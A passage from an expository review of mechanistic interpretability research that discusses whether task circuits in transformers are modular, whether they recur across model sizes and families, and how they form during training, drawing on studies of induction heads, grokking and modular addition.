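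Two tasks can also use the same method with different heads. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 Large, the names and colour tasks shared five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer. In GPT-2 XL they shared none of the top ten, but several of the heads that mattered most for names still acted as movers in the colour task. A network with more heads can have several that do the same job.

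### Combining circuits for string edits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied tasks that are related by design. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols using ten operations. Six operations change a single string: copy, echo (repeat the last symbol), repeat (repeat the whole string), reverse, swap (exchange the first and last symbols) and shift (move the first symbol to the end). The other four join two strings in either order or delete one of them.

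The units here were individual activations, the numbers output by the attention and MLP modules, and so were much smaller than heads. For each operation, the researchers trained a mask to select which activations to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and set the rest to their average values. Every circuit scored at least 0.90 for faithfulness on its own task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some circuits could also do tasks other than their own. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the echo and swap circuits were also good at copying. The copy circuit, the smallest, could not do their tasks. One would expect this if the larger circuits contain a copying routine and add something to it.

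However, scores for whole strings can exaggerate the similarity. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, but most symbols in a swapped string are the same as in a copied one. At the positions where the right answers differ, it scored 0.01 because it was still copying.

Most pairs of circuits overlapped moderately, sharing 20 to 30 per cent of the activations found in at least one of the two. For the reverse, swap and shift circuits, the figure was 36 to 42 per cent. Chance would account for some of this overlap. The largest circuit kept 39 per cent of the model's activations, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 24 per cent. Overlap also did not reliably indicate similar function, since the reverse, swap and shift circuits did worse on other tasks than several circuits that overlapped less.

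If circuits were modules, one might hope to build new abilities by combining them. Mondorf and colleagues took the union of two circuits, meaning every activation that belonged to at least one of them, and got mixed results:

| Circuits combined | Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Fails | Fails | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
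| Swap and reverse | Shift | Fails | Fails | 33% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

Some of the improvement on echo might come from size alone, because a union restores more of the original network, which can echo strings. The last row is evidence against modularity. Adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit more than halved accuracy at reversing, whereas adding an unrelated routine to a well-organised program should leave the existing one intact. The method may have caused part of the drop, because it set activations outside a union to their average values on the first circuit's task.

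### Does removing a circuit harm only its own task?

The most direct test of modularity is to remove one task's circuit and see how the model then does on other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

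For each task they took 1,000 examples and found a separate circuit for each one, consisting of the 10 per cent of units with the highest attribution scores. The circuit for the whole task, S, contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. If C(i) is the circuit for example i, then

reuse = the average over i of |S ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|

which is the share of a typical example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. "Reuse" here means that examples of one task share units, which says nothing yet about sharing between tasks. For that, Li and Subramani defined the specificity gap of a task A:

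gap(A) = (accuracy A loses when its own circuit is removed) − (average accuracy A loses when another task's circuit is removed)

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The 2-point gap would mean that the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

They ran everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient. They applied both methods to components, of which each model has between 234 and 1,188, and to single neurons inside MLP blocks, of which each model has between about 229,000 and 350,000. As a control, they removed random units of the same kinds and number. The last column of the table shows how much more accuracy was lost by removing the task's circuit than by removing random units, as a share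 of the original accuracy.

| Unit | Method | Median reuse across examples | Mean specificity gap | Mean extra loss over random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% |
| Component | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| Neuron | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| Neuron | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

Component circuits are therefore consistent from one example to the next but barely specific to a task. Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit does far more harm than removing random components, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much. Removing a neuron circuit harms its own task much more than others, except on the indirect-object task, where removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. However, hardly any neurons recur from example to example. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

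The component result comes partly from the choice of unit. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit has 24 components, of which 20 to 24 were MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. Almost any two such circuits will share most of their components. This can't fully explain the result, because the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contain many more attention heads, and their gaps under EAP-IG were also below 3 points. The RelP gap of 5.4 points is an average across all five models, with gaps of about 13 points in the two Gemma models and roughly zero in the other three.

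With EAP-IG, the component circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit. Two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.05, so tasks do share parts by the test set out at the start. But the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 (0.16 for neurons). Changing the attribution method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did, so we should be cautious about calling any of these lists of components "the" circuit for a task.

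The shared components seem to do general work. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, as inactive heads often do. Another attended to the relevant parts of each prompt, such as the digits in addition problems and the names in indirect-object sentences. Li and Subramani therefore warn against treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, since every task may need them.

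This means that high overlap alone is weak evidence of a reusable routine, but it doesn't overturn the finding about names and colours. That overlap was between attention heads, whose roles the researchers had traced, and it was much smaller for other tasks. Even in the larger study, overlap was highest for related tasks, such as the two sets of science questions.

Discarding the components that two circuits share mostly failed to isolate the machinery specific to each task. Removing the components found in only one of the two circuits usually harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task, or more. Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks.

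Li and Subramani also followed component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model whose developers have published intermediate versions. Under a stricter rule, which required a component to appear in 95 per cent of examples, reuse was 44 to 67 per cent in the first 32 billion tokens of training. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed at or below 26 per cent on every task for the rest of the main training run of about 4 trillion tokens. The model was near chance on most of the tasks for much of this time, so the high early reuse can't come from a circuit that solves them. A young network may instead treat most inputs alike and learn to distinguish them later.

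### Is the network tangled, or is the unit wrong?

The neuron results suggest that the problem is partly that whole components are too coarse a unit, since the same models look much more separable at the level of neurons. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole block to disable addition can also remove neurons that other tasks use.

Because of superposition, even a single neuron may be too coarse a unit for separating tasks. In the example with a and b, both tasks use both neurons, but each has its own direction in the space of the two neurons. The tasks can therefore be separated by removing a direction, though not by deleting neurons. Subtracting the average of h₁ and h₂ from both removes task A's direction and changes 4 and 2 into 1 and −1. Task A then returns 0, while task B still returns 1.

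If that is the problem, circuits made of learned features should be both specific and consistent. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The feature circuits were just as specific as the neuron circuits and about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons. But mean reuse across examples was only 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for neurons in the same model, and most of the improvement came from addition. A dictionary four times as large didn't help on the three tasks they checked.

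Results on the indirect-object task suggest why. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples did not change accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. This is perhaps unsurprising, since "Mary" and "Tom" are different words. A circuit could use the same method for every name but different features each time, in which case a fixed list of features would miss the shared method.

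The autoencoders also left between 6 and 53 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The researchers kept this remainder in place when they removed features, so some of each task's computation may have survived in it. The experiment therefore shows that one set of learned features doesn't solve the problem, but not whether a better set would.

The choice of unit also matters for scaling. A theory that attributes better performance to a growing number of circuits needs a definition of a single circuit. Neither components nor neurons give a usable count, because six quite different tasks have nearly the same circuit at the level of components, while the circuits for two examples of the same task share almost no neurons.

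### Decomposing the weights

Autoencoders split up a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights that carry the computation out. In the example above, the pair (h₁, h₂) can be written as

(h₁, h₂) = a × (1, 1) + b × (1, −1)

The first term describes a part of the weights that takes in only a, and the second describes a part that takes in only b. Both parts write to the same two neurons, but deleting the first part disables task A and leaves task B intact.

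For a full weight matrix W, the decomposition is

W ≈ Σ u(c) v(c)ᵀ

where the sum runs over the parts c, v(c) is the direction in the input that a part responds to, and u(c) is the direction it writes to. There can be more parts than W has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A correction term makes the sum exact.

A matrix can be split up in endlessly many ways, so the method searches for a decomposition in which any given input needs only a few parts, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. Removing all the unneeded parts at once isn't a sufficient test, because two of them might cancel each other out, so that removing both would leave the output unchanged but removing only one would change it.

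*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested a first version of the method on toy models, including one with superposition and one whose representations were spread over several layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called that version impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. It introduced a replacement that removes unneeded parts at random during training, and demonstrated it on slightly larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It searched for the combinations of removals that would do the most damage, instead of relying on random ones, and trained the decomposition to withstand them.

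In that model, the parts found in attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one pair of heads jointly detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". If this is also true of larger models, a circuit drawn in terms of whole heads will split some mechanisms and combine others. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. If circuits are modular, it should be possible to change a chosen part of the computation in a predictable way, and this edit came closer to doing so than most circuit analyses do.

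Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. A decomposition that holds up when parts are removed adversarially is evidence that this assumption roughly holds for this model. But the evidence concerns one input at a time, so two tasks may still depend on many of the same parts. Removing the parts that one task needs would then harm the other.

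### Training a network with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron can then send information to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

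They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on the training distribution. Removing a task's circuit from a sparse model severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

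The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely, with 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

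This mechanism is much clearer than those in GPT-2 small, but a small circuit isn't necessarily separate from others. The two neurons and the attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. The other 32 may serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues also found that only some nodes in the circuit have a single meaning across the whole training distribution. The sixteenfold difference is therefore evidence that sparse networks confine a task to fewer connections, but it doesn't measure how much removing one task's circuit would harm other tasks, as the specificity gap does.

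*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a weight can be explainable without being a module.

Setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number fixed, makes its circuits smaller but its text prediction worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, but it has more weights in total. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. OpenAI's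 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Sparse models learn under a constraint that dense models don't face, so their circuits show one way a transformer can do a task, which may not be how a dense model does it. Two results hint that the circuits are related. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an existing dense model, with preliminary success. They also studied a sparse model's circuit for deciding how to close a list, which estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar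 ability, which suggests that they too may estimate depth by some kind of average, although nobody has isolated the circuit in them.

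## Do the same circuits appear in small and large networks?

When people say that a small network and a large one have the same circuit, they may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the networks behave the same way, giving the same answers to the same prompts. Long lists cause mistakes in both sparse and dense models, for example, but two networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons. A stronger claim is that the networks use the same algorithm, reaching their answers by the same steps. The strongest is that they have the same arrangement of parts, with similar heads doing each step, in similar numbers and at similar depths.

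A model matches GPT-2 small in behaviour if it completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". It matches in algorithm if it also detects the repeated name and steers attention away from it. To match in arrangement, it would need something like GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads feeding three name movers near the end of the network. The circuits hypothesis requires at least a match in algorithm.

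### Four tasks in the Pythia models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compares models in all three respects. It uses the Pythia family, whose members share a training set and differ mainly in size. Each model comes with 154 versions saved during training on 300 billion tokens, so researchers can follow a circuit as it forms.

The four tasks were choosing the right name, naming a later year, choosing a pronoun ("he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't") and making a verb agree with its subject ("are" after "The keys on the cabinet"). Tigges and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on these tasks. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

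All but the smallest model tended to reach the same final performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster either. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The learning curves of the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, looked more like that of the 160-million-parameter model.

The heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar times. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to name a later year followed immediately. Successor heads, which continue an ordered sequence such as "Thursday, Friday", emerged around the same time. Name movers emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as models improved on the name task or just before.

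Tigges and colleagues suggest that the time these heads take to form limits how fast even a large model can learn the task. Because every model trained on the same data, they also see the shared timing as support for the theory that networks first learn the pieces that are useful most often. But the models also used the same batch size, so models that had seen the same number of tokens had also taken the same number of training steps. The shared timing might be due as much to the training setup as to the data.

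Individual attention heads were replaceable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

To find out whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues worked out the name circuit in the fully trained 160-million model and divided it into three steps. Name movers and copy-suppression heads produce the answer, S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, and induction or duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads. For each step they calculated

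score = (effect of ablating the heads responsible for the step) / (effect of ablating all heads that could influence it)

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer. Once a circuit had formed, its scores did not change dramatically, even when heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that the main steps recur across sizes. Still, a score of 50 per cent means that other heads produce half of the effect, and measurements built around one algorithm can't show what those heads are doing. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model also lacks the duplicate-token heads found in larger models' circuits. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that appeared earlier, help the Pythia models by lowering the score of the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they lower the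 score of the right one.

The arrangement of parts varied most. Larger models used more heads and MLP blocks for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the later-years task, 0.72 for the names and verbs tasks, and 0.6 for the pronouns task, but these figures are rough because they come from only a few models. Circuit size also fluctuated during training, with no clear pattern.

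From 160 million parameters upwards, the larger models used more parts for each task without doing it much better. This matters for the claim that scale mainly adds parts, because the extra heads may not be new circuits with new jobs. They might instead be backups, or they might average out one another's errors.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, may show different trends. They also studied only one family of models, so a different design or training set might have led to less agreement.

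### An ability that only the large model has

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers a multiple-choice question by giving the letter of the right option. Smaller models can't do this task. On a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing.

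The smaller model had some of the necessary knowledge, scoring 32 per cent when the researchers compared its probabilities for the text of each answer instead of the letter. But it was no better than chance on an artificial test that required only matching an option to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues think this skill appears only in large models because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for neural networks.

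Methods developed on small models also worked on Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 heads in all. On multiple-choice questions, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. When researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components on one question with their outputs on another, the model gave the second question's answer with most of its usual accuracy. These components are only the final stage of the circuit, though, and the evidence about the earlier stages is preliminary.

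Some of the parts resemble those in GPT-2. "Correct-letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it to the output, much as name movers copy a name. "Content gatherer" heads collect information from the text of the right answer and pass it to the queries of the correct-letter heads. Merullo and colleagues found heads with a similar role in GPT-2 Medium's colour circuit. A large model's new ability may therefore rely on a combination of familiar kinds of heads, even when no smaller model has the whole circuit.

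It is less clear what the correct-letter heads respond to. The part of their queries and keys that distinguishes the four options fits into three dimensions without loss of performance. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions represent an option's place in the list, in which case the letters shouldn't matter. Changing the punctuation between options indeed made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the difference in loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute.

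The methods carried over to a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small, but the resulting explanation covered ordinary exam questions better than slightly unusual ones. The smaller models had no working circuit to compare, so this work did not test whether circuits recur across sizes.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic are much easier to check than language models, and they don't always learn the same algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

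Many of the networks represent each number as a point on a circle. A network using the Clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a clock face, for example, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

A network using the Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 11 and 2, have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can determine the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. These lines divide the circle into slices, which is how the algorithm got its name.

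Suppose the numbers wrap around at n, and let w = 2πk/n, where k is a whole number that determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. For a candidate answer c, the two algorithms produce the logits

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the right answer. But the extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish the two sums.

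Networks get around this by using several circles with different values of k, because numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the six circles from a Pizza network trained on addition with n = 59, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 32.8 per cent overall, and to zero for certain differences between a and b. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

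The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues blended each head's learned attention with a constant pattern in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention used the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention used the Pizza.

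Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they switched from the Pizza to the Clock, so at an intermediate share a narrow network would tend to learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza. This is direct evidence that increasing a network's size can change its algorithm while it still performs perfectly. However, the networks were tiny, with widths between 32 and 512, and ordinary transformers don't blend their attention with a constant pattern.

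Deeper transformers were also less likely to arrange the numbers in circles. By a strict criterion, 34 per cent of those with one layer did, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Other networks placed the numbers on lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind those arrangements for future work.

### Does the same algorithm mean the same circuit?

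*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied a broader set of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two reorderings of five objects into one. It proposed that networks convert each input into a matrix, multiply the matrices, and compare the result with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so this method amounts to the Clock.

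Each task has several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use any selection of them. In modular addition, each set corresponds to a different value of k. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks varied in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order, even when they differed only in the random starting point of training.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished two versions of universality. The strong version holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while the weak version holds only that models follow common principles, which they implement somewhat arbitrarily. They considered their results compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

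If two networks of the same size can differ in their circuits, a difference between one small and one large network may not be due to size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train several networks at each size and show that their circuits differ more between sizes than among networks of the same size.

Researchers later disputed the common algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different kind of circuit. Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence for their account. It explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in their main network's logits, and ablating the rest did not change the loss. If such evidence can still lead to the wrong algorithm,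 claims that two language models share an algorithm deserve some caution, because the evidence for them is usually weaker.

McCracken and colleagues think the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

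In a network, groups of neurons with different values of k play a similar role. McCracken and colleagues model the logit of candidate c as

h(c) = Σ cos(2πk(c − a − b)/n)

where the sum runs over the values of k that the network has learned. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the terms add up fully. For wrong answers some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The number of values needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of n. The researchers found this pattern in transformers of both the Clock and the Pizza type, and in simpler networks without attention.

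Whether that makes the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm depends on why we are comparing them. In a theory of scaling based on counting the skills a network has acquired, we could reasonably count them as one. Someone who wants to predict a network's mistakes needs to distinguish them, because Pizza networks, unlike Clock networks, have trouble with opposite numbers. Almost any two successful networks look alike if described abstractly enough, so saying they share an algorithm is informative only if the description rules out some way of doing the task.

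### Attention type and model family

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a model's family may matter as much as its size, but both have serious weaknesses. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, every attention head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share their keys and values. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80 per cent of the possible damage to a task:

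| Model | Choosing a name | Continuing repeated tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The facts column uses facts that all three models in a family know. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight ablations instead of one.)

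Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. On the second and third tasks, concentration differs far more between the model families than within them. But the families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

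The counts also aren't directly comparable, because disabling a shared value in Qwen2.5 affects every head that uses it. That is six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. The six ablations for repeated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore have disabled up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The gap on factual recall is too large for this to explain.

That gap has another possible explanation. In the two larger Qwen models, ablating the same group of heads in the first layer did the most damage for both names and facts. A group that early may do general work that most tasks need, like the shared components that Li and Subramani found. If so, removing it would break both tasks even though it is specific to neither. Venkatesh's control ablations targeted other layers, so they can't rule this out.

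Pythia-160M did much worse than random guessing on the repeated tokens, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no functional induction heads. But Tigges and colleagues found working induction heads in that model's name circuit. Venkatesh's study gives good reason to test attention type in matched models, though it doesn't show that attention type matters more than size.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) finds that circuits in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families are partly similar. The paper matches features by how strongly their activations correlate, then divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Similarity by this measure was 0.67 to 0.82 between a small and a large Llama model, and 0.38 to 0.73 between families.

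These figures deserve little weight. The method leaves out attention circuits, and, as Olah and colleagues pointed out, correlated activations are weak evidence that two features are the same. For modular addition with n = 113, the paper describes features at frequencies corresponding to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and 113. The paper also scores each circuit relative to its full model without saying how accurate the full models were, so a circuit could score well on a task that neither it nor the model can do.

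### What to expect of a larger model

If a small model already does a task well, its circuit for that task is a reasonable first guess at the circuit in larger models of the same family. The main steps will probably recur, carried out by similar kinds of heads, but the number of heads and the locations of backups are much less likely to match. The guess is less secure for much larger models, because Tigges and colleagues compared algorithms only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

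Researchers need separate evidence to show that models share an algorithm if the models come from different families or use different types of attention. If a large model has an ability that a small one lacks, the small model's circuits can suggest what kinds of parts to look for, but not how those parts fit together.

Average performance can also hide a failure of the first guess. For example, a larger model that relies on the same steps as GPT-2 small should also make more mistakes when the sentence repeats "Mary" as well as "John". If it doesn't, it may use another algorithm or an added step that a search for the familiar heads would miss.

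## Do circuits form suddenly during training?

The parts of a circuit often do nothing useful on their own. An induction head can't attend to the right token unless a previous-token head has prepared the keys, and the previous-token head is useless if no later head uses its output. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a slight change would lower the loss. This makes it puzzling that such circuits form at all, and is also a reason to expect them to form abruptly.

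A model with two numbers shows why. Suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths u and v, its output is the product uv, and the right output is 1. If the loss is ½(1 − uv)², gradient descent changes the strengths at the rates

du/dt = (1 − uv) × v and dv/dt = (1 − uv) × u

where t is training time. Each part improves at a rate that depends on how strong the other already is. If both start at 0.01, the product takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, and by then the loss has fallen by only 19 per cent. The product needs just 2.2 more units to reach 0.9, when 99 per cent of the loss is gone. A circuit with a single part would show no such delay, because its loss would fall fastest at the very start.

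Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, suggest that real circuits form this way. Early in training, every part of a circuit is rough, so improving any one part hardly lowers the loss. As the parts improve, the gradients on all of them grow together, producing a phase change, which is a sharp improvement over a short period of training. They call this a hypothesis, but one of their experiments supports it. They trained small transformers on sequences of random tokens in which one stretch was repeated. Neighbouring random tokens are unrelated, so a previous-token head could not lower the loss by itself. The loss still fell sharply at one point in training, as induction heads formed.

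### The induction bump

Language models trained on ordinary text go through a similar change. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict better as it gets further into a text, and measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. At first the difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start.

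Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a small bump there, where loss fell visibly faster than before or after. Loss is averaged over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly affect it, so a visible bump implies a widespread change. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the two previous times.

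Two things can happen at the same time without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each attention head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. In "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the key at "ley" can then contain information about "Durs" without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than before. This fits the idea that the usual delay comes from waiting for two parts to develop together.

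In small models without MLP blocks, knocking out the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues did no knockouts on them and had only about 15 saved versions of each to compare. They also note that models might learn how to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

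*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a cleaner case in a two-layer model trained to label an item using examples in its prompt. For a while, the model chose at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the induction heads in the second layer were producing the answers.

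The change happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It looks abrupt because this window is only 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training run, but the window is as long as all the training before it.

### Grokking in modular addition

Some networks memorise their training examples early and then, much later, abruptly begin to get new examples right. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

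The finished network used the Clock algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how its weights add the angles. The network first converts a and b into sines and cosines, and then combines them according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

with w = 2πk/113. This network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the Clock formula, cos(w(a + b − c)), over the five circles explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

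Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier versions of the network and look for signs of it. They used two main measures:

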